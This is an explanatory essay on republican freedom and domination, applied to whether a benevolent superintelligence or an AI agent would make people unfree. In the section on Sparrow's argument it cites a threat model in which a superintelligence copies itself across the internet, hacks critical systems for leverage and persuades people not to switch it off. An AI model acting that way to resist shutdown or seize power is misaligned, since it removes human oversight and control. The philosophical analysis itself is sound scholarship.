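# Domination by artificial intelligence: whether people under benevolent AI control are free

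## What republican freedom and domination mean

Republican freedom is a conception of political liberty in which a person is free when nobody else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. Its opposite, domination, is being subject to such power, whether or not the holder ever uses it. The name refers to the Roman republic and its admirers, not to any modern party. Roman lawyers defined the free citizen by contrast with the slave, and English parliamentarians used the same contrast against Charles I. In the 1990s, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the idea as a theory for present-day politics. The theory bears on artificial intelligence because an AI system, or the company or government that runs it, might hold great power over people and use it only for their good.

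### The kindly master

The standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master. The law allows the master to whip or confine this person at will. The master never does, and the enslaved person spends each day more or less as they please. The question is whether the enslaved person is free.

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969) defines "negative" freedom as the absence of interference by other people. The wider the area in which others leave someone alone, the freer that person is. Berlin accepted that a "liberal-minded despot" might therefore leave subjects more liberty than a democracy would, because who governs people is a separate question from how far the government interferes with them. If the same reasoning applies to slavery, an enslaved person whose master leaves them alone is free, or nearly so.

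The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out further implications of equating freedom with non-interference that many people find hard to accept. A kind master's slaves would be freer than a cruel master's. A slave who learned to read his master's moods, and so stayed in his favor, would grow freer over the years. A colony that its empire barely governed would lose freedom by becoming independent if its new government passed more laws. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the American colonies were in servitude even though they were lightly governed, because a power that can compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last.

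These are appeals to intuition, and Berlin had a reply. He insisted that liberty is one good among several and that nothing is gained by calling the others liberty. In his view, colonised peoples who resent their dependence may want status or self-government, which are worth wanting but are not liberty. Skinner (2002), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, tries to show that dependence does limit liberty. His evidence comes from the English parliaments of the early seventeenth century, where critics of the crown argued that if the king could imprison or tax at his own discretion, their liberties were mere favours and they were slaves in the Roman sense, people in someone else's power. Dependence of this kind changes what people do. Tacitus described Roman senators competing to flatter the emperor Tiberius although nobody was coercing them. Skinner points out that threats, too, work through the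 victim's own calculation of what is safe to do, so anyone who grants that threats reduce freedom has no good reason to deny that dependence does.

Skinner's argument rests on people being aware of their dependence, and he grants in a footnote that if they knew the ruler would never interfere, they would be under no constraint. A sufficiently reliable kind master would then leave people free. Skinner apparently takes a stricter view in his later book, *Liberty as Independence* (2025). According to a review of it, Engelsberg Ideas' *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, he holds that it makes no difference whether the husband is kind or the despot enlightened.

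Pettit says explicitly in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that however benevolent the master, the enslaved person chooses as they wish only because the master wants them to be able to. He holds that the same is true of a wife whose husband has legal powers she lacks, and of an employee whose employer may dismiss staff at will, even if the husband or employer would rather not have the power.

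### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit's best-known definition of domination dates from 1997. As Gädeke reports it in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), one party dominates another to the extent that it has (1) the capacity to interfere (2) on an arbitrary basis (3) in certain choices open to the other.

Interfering with a choice means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. If a neighbour drives over your bicycle, you can no longer ride it. If the neighbour slashes a tyre, you have a worse option, which is to ride after a repair. If the neighbour convinces you that only idiots cycle, they have misrepresented the option without changing it. Penalties also replace options, since a fine turns an act into a different and costlier one. An offer that you can refuse is not interference,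 because it adds an option and leaves the others unchanged.

Domination requires the capacity to interfere with someone's choices, but not the use of that capacity. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. This power gives the doorkeeper what Pettit calls standby control over whoever walks through.

An employer who may dismiss people for any reason or none has arbitrary power over them. An employer who may dismiss only on grounds that the staff helped to settle, and who must defend each dismissal before an independent tribunal, has much less such power. Arbitrary power need not be random, since an employee who can predict the boss perfectly is still at the boss's mercy. Discretionary power is also not always arbitrary. The US Federal Reserve has wide discretion over monetary policy, but republicans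 need not object as long as it is held to goals and limits that are common knowledge.

Power extends only to "certain choices". An employer may have power over what you say in public, because you fear for your job, but not over whom you marry. Husbands under traditional family law had power over far more of their wives' lives. The choices must also be ones that the person could otherwise make. On Pettit's account, someone too ill to travel is neither free nor unfree to travel, because nobody else's will is involved. The choices that matter most to Pettit are the basic liberties, such as speech, religion, association, movement and changing one's job.

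### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

By 2012 Pettit had come to prefer the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination explains that people naturally contrast "arbitrary" power with power that has good reasons or purposes behind it. On that reading, a master who gave orders only for excellent reasons would not have arbitrary power, and the theory would lose its central example. Pettit's earlier work invited the misreading a little, because he connected arbitrary power with a failure to track the interests of the people under it, though he meant interests that those people would themselves avow. "Uncontrolled" shifts attention from the quality of the decisions to who controls the person making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism treats the new word as a clarification, not a change of view.

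In Pettit's account, interference does not dominate a person who controls it. In one of his cases, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads for them, Bob refuses. He interferes with her choice by blocking what she wants at that moment, but he does not dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions and must answer to her.

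Republicans understand law in much the same way. On Pettit's view, a law takes away no republican freedom if citizens share equally in controlling the state that imposes it, and it may increase that freedom by curbing what employers or husbands can do. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, held that every coercive law takes away some liberty. The analogy between law and Andrea's case is imperfect, because she wrote Bob's instructions herself, while one citizen among millions writes almost none of the law. Saying that a fair share of control is enough seems to bring a moral judgement into what Pettit wants to be a descriptive test. Republicans also disagree about whether effective public rules could supply the control, or whether only the affected people could.

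Proper control over power does not secure everything that people want from freedom. A community could have public, properly controlled rules that govern life down to the smallest detail. Nobody there would dominate anybody, but people would have hardly anything left to choose. Most republicans accept for this sort of reason that non-interference has some value of its own. Pettit allows that it could decide between two regimes that did equally well in republican terms.

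### Freedom that survives a change of mind

Suppose the kindly master promises never to use the whip. He can take the promise back, and the enslaved person cannot hold him to it. Republicans therefore ask what would happen if the powerful party wanted to interfere. If nothing would stop them, the other person is already unfree, even while the two are on good terms. Philosophers call this the robustness requirement.

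Berlin argued that if freedom only required the option you prefer to be open, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. He thought this was absurd, and concluded that your other options must be open too, including those you don't want. Pettit extends the argument to other people's preferences. He holds that a free person must be able to choose either way, whatever they or anyone else prefers. Otherwise people could become free by flattering those with the power to stop them.

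Critics including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that republican freedom amounts to secure non-interference, which Berlin's theory can also value. Pettit answers that an exceptionally benevolent master may give you that security and is still your master, and that republicans aim to reduce his power over you rather than improve how he uses it. This answer will not persuade anyone who doubts that a person with a kindly master is unfree, but it shows that the two sides would recommend different remedies.

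Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit lists several things that can vary: whether the ability to interfere rests on a lucky opportunity or a lasting advantage, whether its holder actually uses it, whether interference would remove an option or only make it less attractive, and how much difficulty or danger the interferer would face. A mugger in an alley has a lucky opportunity, while a husband under a patriarchal legal code has a lasting advantage. Laws against domestic violence reduce husbands' domination of their wives by making violence risky, though not impossible. Children's rights have reduced parents' power without abolishing it.

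Pettit's list also includes how psychologically congenial the powerful party finds intrusion. This fits poorly with the claim that kindness is irrelevant, since it seems to allow that a master who could hardly bring himself to interfere dominates somewhat less than one who would enjoy it. Nothing in Pettit's examples suggests that such reluctance could eliminate the domination.

Power over choices comes in degrees, but for Pettit, being a free person is more like a status that citizens hold equally. Beaumont's *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* accordingly distinguishes two senses of personal freedom in Pettit's work, one that is all-or-nothing and one that comes in degrees.

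### What domination is not

Domination is easy to confuse with interference and coercion, which people also object to. Bob does not dominate Andrea when he interferes with her, and the kindly master dominates without interfering. Domination doesn't require coercion either, since Tacitus's senators grovelled although nobody used force or threatened them.

Domination is also different from harm. Weather and disease harm people but don't dominate them, because there is no will behind them that could have chosen otherwise. The enslaved person in the example is dominated even if healthy and well fed.

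Influence is harder to classify. A friend who talks you out of a plan with honest arguments changes your mind without interfering with your options. Lying to you is interference because it misrepresents an option, and manipulation is interference too. Very persuasive people could presumably deceive or manipulate others whenever they liked, which is one reason some critics think the theory implies that domination is nearly everywhere.

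Inequality of wealth does not amount to domination either. Pettit observes that everyone in a country may have the same secure liberty to travel, even though only a few can afford a chauffeur or a private plane. Poverty becomes a republican concern when it leaves someone dependent on the goodwill of an employer or a benefactor, and preventing this could in practice justify a good deal of redistribution. Equal power, however, does not guarantee freedom. Andreas Schmidt gives the example of two evenly matched gunslingers in a lawless place, each able to kill the other at will. He concludes that they dominate each other, though other philosophers think that domination requires unequal standing and that the gunslingers have a different problem.

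### Private power, state power and the eyeball test

Roman republicans had separate words for domination by private parties (*dominium*) and domination by the state (*imperium*). Without criminal and civil law, people live at the mercy of whoever is stronger, but a state strong enough to protect them from employers, husbands and gangs can also dominate them. Pettit proposes putting the state under shared popular control through elections, entrenched rights, independent courts and media, and channels for challenging officials' decisions. Some people will still dislike any given law, but they should be able to regard it as tough luck under a system that answers to them as much as to anyone, rather than as the work of a will that is hostile or indifferent to them.

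For relations between private persons, Pettit offers the eyeball test. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that another's power to interfere might inspire. Because the test depends on whether people have good reason for fear, rather than whether they feel it, a defiant slave who stares the master down is still dominated, while a timid person who cringes before neighbours with no power over them is not. Likewise, a kindly master still dominates an enslaved person who is fond of him and feels no fear, because that person still has good reason to avoid displeasing him.

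How much protection is enough to pass the test depends on judgement by local standards, so the test does not produce a measurement. We can state the basic contrast with Berlin's theory more exactly by asking whether a powerful party interferes and whether the people affected control its power to interfere. The two theories disagree about the kindly master and about the tax.

| Case | Interferes? | Controlled by those affected? | Freedom as non-interference | Republican freedom |
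|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel master whips and confines an enslaved person | Yes | No | Unfree | Unfree |
| A kindly master leaves an enslaved person alone | No | No | Free | Unfree |
| A state under its citizens' shared control taxes them | Yes | Yes | Less free | Free |
| The same state leaves its citizens' religion alone | No | Yes | Free | Free |

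## The argument that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master

Writers on artificial intelligence picture the kindly master as a pet owner. The image goes back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early robot, quotes his warning that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

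In the article, Minsky's remark about pets follows a warning about a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear defences and comes to rank efficiency above its ethical obligations. He was describing a disaster whose survivors might become pets if things went well from there. Minsky also told Darrach that nothing would guarantee that machines considered human interests unless people ensured it, which would not be easy.

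Others have since welcomed the idea. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One AI developer at a large laboratory told Teslo that it was not his preferred future but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had been in the city for three weeks and was not conducting a survey, but some of the people building the technology clearly hold this view.

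Some AI research also aims to produce a kind owner. In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about how to create "Friendly AI". The concern was that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain, could destroy people without hating them if its goals took no account of them. Researchers therefore look for ways to give it a lasting concern for human interests before it becomes too powerful to correct. This work overlaps with alignment, the attempt to make an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend or value. According to Luck, an aligned AI has only goals that fit with ours, while a friendly one is well disposed towards us in general but may have some goals that don't fit.

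In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even if this project succeeded completely, people would still be slaves. He said he struggled to form an opinion on whether superintelligence was coming, but he assumed that it might and asked whether the best case would be desirable.

To explain why the best case matters, Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most of us fly even though a crash would kill us, because we will probably arrive safely. Suppose instead that the best we could hope for was a hijacking that ended, after a few traumatic days, with everyone getting off alive. We could then refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash, as long as staying home was no worse.

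### The premises

Luck sets out Sparrow's reasoning as a series of numbered premises. With the point about friendliness given a line of its own, the argument runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free while another party can interfere in their choices at will.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
4. Making the superintelligence friendly changes what it wants to do, but leaves its power intact.
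5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.
6. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes his account of freedom from Pettit. Luck illustrates this account with Pettit's example of a horse that goes wherever it pleases, but only as long as its rider allows it.

Sparrow takes the prediction that a superintelligence would have the power to interfere at will from the people he is criticising. They worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they think nobody could stop an unfriendly one. Anyone who shares that worry has already accepted the prediction, so Sparrow's argument is especially awkward for them. Someone who thinks that people could always switch the machine off need not accept it.

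Other philosophers have defended the prediction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it switched on. They compare controlling a superintelligence determined to resist to small children controlling an adult. The comparison shows how large a gap they have in mind, but it is not evidence that such a gap will open. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, more cautiously find it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to. Sparrow's argument needs only this conditional claim, since unused power is enough for domination.

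One objection is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only when this was good for us, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. Pettit's 1997 definition supports him, because nothing would force a friendly superintelligence to follow people's interests. It would do so only because it wanted to, and it might follow its own view of what those interests were. Luck points out that Pettit regards this kind of paternalism as a clear example of domination, and that the superintelligence's view might well be the better one, though for Pettit this would make no difference.

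Sparrow also expects that people would pander to a superintelligence in case it turned against them, much as cats and dogs work to please their owners. This prediction is weaker than the rest of his argument, because people who were certain that the machine was friendly would have no reason to pander. Under Skinner's earlier account of dependence, they would presumably be free, so Sparrow needs Pettit's stricter view to argue that they are unfree.

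### A superintelligence that asks first

A friendly superintelligence need not be paternalistic. It could ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions. Sparrow, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes this as an AI that acts as an executive and leaves legislation to us. He concedes that the idea has some merit, since people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends.

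Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that a government must listen to reasons and justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and that something must stop it if they are not convinced. For Sparrow, the final check is that citizens can overthrow their government. A superintelligence might listen to people more patiently than any government ever has, but if it stopped listening, they could do nothing about it.

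The ability to overthrow a ruler may be too much to require for freedom. No single citizen has it, and many citizens of free countries could not be sure of succeeding even together. Pettit asks only that people be able to contest decisions "more or less effectively", which they mostly do through courts, elections and public argument. Sparrow can reply that officials obey courts and accept election results partly because they could not hold out against everyone else if they refused. If so, these checks work because overthrow is possible, and a superintelligence that could defeat everyone at once would be free to ignore them. The reply is plausible, but it leaves open whether something other than the threat of overthrow could make a ruler respect these checks.

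Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar verdict by looking at existing institutions. Legislators let central banks act independently, but they understand monetary policy well enough to judge the results, and they occasionally change a bank's mandate. People could also have a formal power to override a superintelligence, but Rost argues that this would not be enough if they lacked the practical ability to use it, and that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate its citizens if they could not effectively contest its decisions. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution, limiting its mandate or replacing its officials, but these remedies do not help if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

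Rost also thinks that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that it was not designed to address what it would mean to contest the decisions of something far more capable than oneself. This makes the verdict less secure than it looks. A theory built for relations between human beings may condemn a superintelligence simply because no superintelligence could meet its requirements. Rost considers a version of this worry and replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. These results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit a superintelligence.

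Even a machine that never resisted might be impossible to remove. When Darrach asked why people could not just unplug a computer that got out of hand, Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians, who he estimated were only about three years behind in AI, would then have the country at their mercy. People who got their food, medicine and defence from a friendly superintelligence might have every legal right to dismiss it but depend on it too much to do so.

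### Sparrow's conclusion

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk that research will lead to superintelligence, concern for human freedom gives us a strong reason to halt it. He regards work on making superintelligence friendly as a distraction from the choice of whether to halt the research. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise, and that the benefits would have to be spectacular.

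Most calls for a halt are based on concerns about safety. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Arguments from safety would lose their force if researchers found a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, but Sparrow's argument would still apply because he already assumes that the machine is friendly.

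Sparrow also tries to explain why so many people discuss whether AI will be friendly and so few discuss the power it would have. He suspects that one cause is the influence of the negative idea of liberty that Berlin defended, and that the other is self-interest. Some of the organisations that study friendly AI have taken money from technology billionaires, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. If even a benevolent dictator makes people unfree, people might start to ask whether the wealth and influence of these funders are compatible with freedom. Sparrow thinks that the culture of technology companies has a similar effect, encouraging writers to list the benefits of AI without mentioning the loss of freedom. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* also traces talk of superintelligence to centres of power and not to any scientific consensus, and notes that the people who predict superintelligence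 most loudly are building the systems they warn about.

This explanation is speculative, and Sparrow words it that way. He shows who paid for the research, but not that the money changed what anyone wrote. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations whose funding he cites, now campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence. Writers on AI risk have not ignored power altogether, since many of them fear that humanity will lose control of its future. But they have mostly had in mind machines that do not care about people, and Sparrow's complaint is fairer when applied to their treatment of benevolent AI.

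### Which kinds of power people would lose

Losing control of the future and being under another's power are different things, and Sparrow's argument directly concerns only the second. Adam Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, where power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. The domination is merely potential if the systems have this power without using it, and active if they use it.
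- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or find meaning in what they do.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales is writing about AI systems that lack concern for human flourishing. If the definitions are applied to a benevolent superintelligence, the only kind of disempowerment that follows from its power alone is potential domination. He thinks sufficiently capable and widespread AI systems would probably dominate people in this sense, but some might build institutions that restrained the others or made their power legitimate.

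Whether a benevolent superintelligence would even potentially dominate people also depends on what makes power illegitimate, a question on which Bales stays mostly neutral. He uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Bales also mentions the view that power over people involves domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. A benevolent superintelligence would easily pass that test but fail Pettit's, because people could not control whether it kept acting for their benefit.

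Active domination would depend on how the superintelligence behaved. According to Bales, AI systems might exercise power over people to use their labour or to stop them from getting in the way. A machine that could do every job better than people would have little use for their labour, and a very powerful one would have little to fear from them. But a benevolent machine might also exercise power to stop people from harming themselves or each other. On Pettit's account, a superintelligence that banned dangerous sports because it cared about the people who play them would be actively dominating those people, unless they controlled the decision. A superintelligence that stepped in only when asked would not be actively dominating people.

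Incapacitation is the harm a benevolent superintelligence would be most likely to avoid. Bales points out that one party can gain the power to do things without taking it from anyone else. Someone who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and also enables other people to do more. A superintelligence that cured diseases and ended poverty would enable people to do a great deal. It is less clear whether people would be incapacitated if the machine arranged everything so well that they stopped building their lives for themselves and, like pets, flourished through no effort of their own.

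People could be disenfranchised even under a benevolent superintelligence. Bales imagines a future in which people keep control of most of the Earth and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build their own civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would then have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, and suggests that the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation would be morally good. A superintelligence would not disenfranchise humanity as long as it carried out human decisions.

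Solving alignment could replace the problem of an AI master with that of a human one, because humanity can keep its influence while almost everyone loses theirs. In Bales's sense, people are not disenfranchised as a species if a single human dictator decides the course of civilisation. A superintelligence that obeyed one person perfectly would therefore leave humanity in charge but put everyone else under that person's power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AI could have far more power than any existing technology gives anyone.

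### Which premises are open to dispute

Critics can reject the claim that people who are dominated are not free. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican view to AI, notes that Ian Carter and others have instead defended the view that freedom is non-interference. On their view, a superintelligence that left people alone would leave them free, or at least would not make them unfree merely by being powerful. Some people who object to the pet's position may also think the problem is inferiority rather than a loss of freedom. Sparrow himself appeals to status when he says that people could never look a superintelligence in the eye as its equals.

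There are factual and philosophical reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could interfere at will. Bales notes that Yann LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on AI, take the threat seriously. Even if very capable systems arrive, there may be several, and people might ally with some against the others. The philosophical doubts concern what "at will" means. Domination requires a will, and an AI may have none of its own, in which case the master would be whoever directs it. And if there is almost no chance that a superintelligence would use its power against people, it is debatable whether the mere possibility makes them unfree.

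Sparrow claims that a superintelligence would still have power over people even if it were friendly. This claim would fail if designers could fix the machine's values so firmly that it could never want to harm anyone, though he doubts they could. It would also fail if being friendly included building and respecting checks on the machine's power that people could really use.

Finally, someone could accept that a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree and still want one. Even if people should want to be free, it does not follow that they should want freedom more than an end to disease and poverty, or more than protection from an unfriendly superintelligence built by somebody else. Luck makes this point by comparing a friendly superintelligence to God, who would also have uncontrolled power over people but whom many people would still like to exist.

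## Whether a machine can be a master, or only the people behind it

Sparrow's argument treats the superintelligence itself as the master. If an AI is only an elaborate tool, he has misidentified the master, and people who want to be free should worry about whoever controls the AI.

### What it takes to be a master

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. In Lovett's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "to be dominated is to have a master". A flood can ruin a farmer more thoroughly than a landlord could, but the farmer has reason to flatter only the landlord. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit therefore count only individuals and "suitably organized groups" as possible masters.

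In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts something as an agent if it can reliably, though not infallibly, bring about a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents work out a new plan for whatever comes up, like a local council trying to reduce dangers to the public. Others have a ready plan for each of a limited number of situations, like the lifesavers the council hires to watch the beach. Pettit used to say that only agents like the council have a will. He now sets that restriction aside, at least for the sake of discussion, and allows that lifesavers with unlimited power to decide who may swim would dominate the swimmers. This makes it easier for a narrow AI system to qualify as a master.

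Read literally, the definition includes even a thermostat, which keeps a room at twenty degrees as the weather changes. But Pettit adds that dominators must be aware of their power, because someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere isn't really able to. If a bank clerk's password happens to open your account but the clerk doesn't know that it does, the clerk does not yet dominate you.

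Companies can be agents too. Lovett and Pettit count a group as an agent only if its members have organised themselves to form fairly reliable common judgements, keep fairly coherent common purposes, and coordinate their efforts accordingly. Shoppers whose purchases together push up the price of bread do none of this. People who join a boycott coordinate for one purpose, but have no procedure for deciding anything else. A company usually has a hierarchy that decides what it will do in many situations, and can promote or dismiss staff to make them comply.

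A company's will can differ from the will of its managers because, as the philosopher Christian List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a bank closes an account if and only if the customer broke the terms, the breach was serious and the bank gave a warning. Three officers vote on each point separately. Each officer doubts a different point, so each would keep the account open. But every point passes by two votes to one, so the bank closes the account.

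List, who developed this theory of group agents with Pettit, holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He describes companies as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. Anyone who accepts that a company can be a master therefore cannot rule out a machine merely because it isn't human.

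### Four systems

A housing office might use a formula that pays part of the rent for any household that has an income below a set figure and has lived in the district for two years. The formula has no goal, so it would not adjust if it excluded the families the office wanted to help. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, put fixed responses of this kind at the bottom of their scale, alongside motion-sensitive light switches. The master, if there is one, is whoever can rewrite the formula at will. Tenants may even be freer under a published formula that officials must follow than under an official with wide discretion.

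A learned credit score is more complicated because it comes from a statistical model fitted to the records of past borrowers. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A scoring model may represent a good deal about an applicant, but after training it does little else. Chai and Railton observe that people don't usually regard systems that recognise digits or predict protein structures as agents, because those systems only predict and classify. The same is true of a scoring model, and the lender decides what to do with the score.

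The lender still has the power even if it doesn't know why a particular score came out low, just as an employer who can dismiss people on a hunch is still their master even if he can't explain the hunch. The case is harder if the lender connects the model to software that tries different credit limits, tracks who repays, and adjusts the limits to raise profits. The combined system starts to resemble Pettit's lifesavers. It might still fail his awareness condition, because it can work without representing that there are borrowers whose choices it could restrict.

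The third system is a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task. The housing office tells it to reduce fraud and lets it read files, write to tenants and freeze payments. It breaks the task into steps, checks the results and changes its plan when something fails. Its outward behaviour fits Pettit's definition rather well, but people disagree about whether it really has beliefs and goals.

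Sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots" that produce words which fit their input statistically. They also doubt that a model has stable beliefs, since it may contradict itself when two people word the same question differently. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers that a system trained only to predict text could still develop internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites researchers who found that language models represent space and time in ways that held up when the prompts varied, and that individual units track positions in both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers agents built on top of such models, which store English sentences that their designers intend to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. It concludes that on a wide range of theories these agents do have beliefs and desires,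 though it allows that anyone who ties belief closely to the internal workings of human minds may disagree.

Inconsistent answers seem to be weaker evidence against an agent being a master than against a chatbot being one. A system that sticks to a task while obstacles come and go must be consistent about something, even if its answers to unrelated questions vary.

Another objection is that a program only executes its code, so it cannot interfere "at will". List replies that human beings are also made of mindless parts. To explain why the agent froze one tenant's payment and not another's, we may have to describe it as choosing between options based on its goal, and he takes the need for such explanations as evidence that it really is an agent. He holds that a system has free will if it has goals, alternatives to choose from and control over its actions. Deterministic code doesn't rule this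 out if free will is compatible with determinism, as almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey believed. List's test is lenient, and he leaves open whether any current system passes it. But it suits the question about domination, because if tenants do best by working out the agent's goals and avoiding conflict with it, their situation is much more like dealing with a landlord than with a natural hazard such as a flood.

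Chai and Railton raise a different doubt: today's AI agents have limited autonomy because people mostly set their final goals, leaving them to choose only sub-goals and plans. But a plantation overseer also took his goals from the owner, and he was still a master to the people in the field. On balance, a current language-model agent probably meets Pettit's definition. It can usually list its tools and what they would do, which partly meets his awareness condition. Its power depends on what its operator has connected it to.

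A superintelligence would easily meet the requirements for being a master, provided that it pursued goals. A friendly one pursues goals by definition, since it aims at people's good. A machine that answered every question better than any human but pursued no goals would be a tool, and the master would be whoever could ask it questions.

### Whether a master must be conscious

Consciousness is not among these requirements. List argues that it would bear on whether we owe an AI moral consideration for its own sake, a separate question from whether the AI is an agent. Republicans can hardly disagree, since they believe that states and companies dominate people, and few of them think that a company has experiences. Pettit says that a dominator must be aware of its power. For a company, this can only mean that the information is available to it and can guide what it does. A machine could be aware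 in that sense without feeling anything.

Readers who still feel that only something with an inner life can have a will, or have people at its mercy, should also deny that the customer was at the mercy of the bank that closed the account against the judgement of all its officers. They could say that only the bank's staff had power over the customer, but then it is hard to say whose will the customer depended on.

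### The operator as master

Even if an AI is an agent, someone else may be the master. List compares the makers of an autonomous system to parents, who shape their children but do not determine everything the children do as adults. The comparison supports treating an AI as a master in its own right only once it has become independent, as grown children do, and an AI that its operator can retrain or delete at any time is not independent.

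For this reason, most republican writing about existing AI names people or companies. *Digital Domination* holds that algorithms give technology executives and other parties, including foreign ones, power over domestic politics. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, distinguishes the "shapers", who develop and deploy a system, from the "affected", who use it or live with its results. She argues that the shapers dominate the affected for three connected reasons: they make the important decisions, the technology is so opaque that it is hard to hold them to account, and the legal and economic order gives them more power while making it harder for everyone else to challenge them. Operators may even choose the values that guide how an AI treats people.

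Maas's account fits the credit score and the housing formula well, because neither could itself be a master. But "shapers" covers parties whose interests may differ. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system from a software company has power over its patients, and may itself be at the company's mercy if the company can change the system overnight.

Looking for a person behind the machine may also lead only to another artificial agent, such as a company. List recalls the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Some philosophers now ask whether a company and its AI could form a single agent. At a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*,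 David Storrs-Fox spoke on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy. If a company relies on an AI both to form its judgements and to act on them, it may make little sense to ask which is the master and which the instrument.

### Domination without a master

Suppose every lender in a country buys credit scores from models trained on much the same records. A woman with a low score applies to all of them, and they all refuse her. No single lender could have shut her out, since she would have gone to another. The lenders have not agreed on anything, so they are no more a group agent than shoppers whose purchases raise the price of bread. On Lovett and Pettit's account, she has no master over her access to credit, although she cannot get a loan and has nobody to appeal to.

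Theorists of structural domination believe that cases like this reveal a gap in the standard theory. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke argues that domination pervades whole societies, and that we misunderstand it if we treat it as the work of individual wrongdoers. A woman in a patriarchal society might avoid every relationship that would give a particular man power over her. Gädeke thinks she would still be dominated, because her society decides who she is and what she must do without giving her a voice. Gädeke accepts that individuals can dominate too, as long as laws and customs of this kind stand behind them. Rafeeq Hasan goes further in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), arguing that individuals as such never dominate anyone. In his view, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker.

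The same analysis applies to digital platforms. Each new user makes a platform more useful to the others, so a few companies tend to run infrastructure that nearly everyone depends on, including governments. Someone who leaves one platform usually has to join another that works in much the same way, and long habit makes the arrangement feel normal. A right to leave or a consent checkbox therefore does little to free anyone. The encyclopedia suggests that warehouse and delivery workers under algorithmic managers may have something like a master, even though no agent fills that role.

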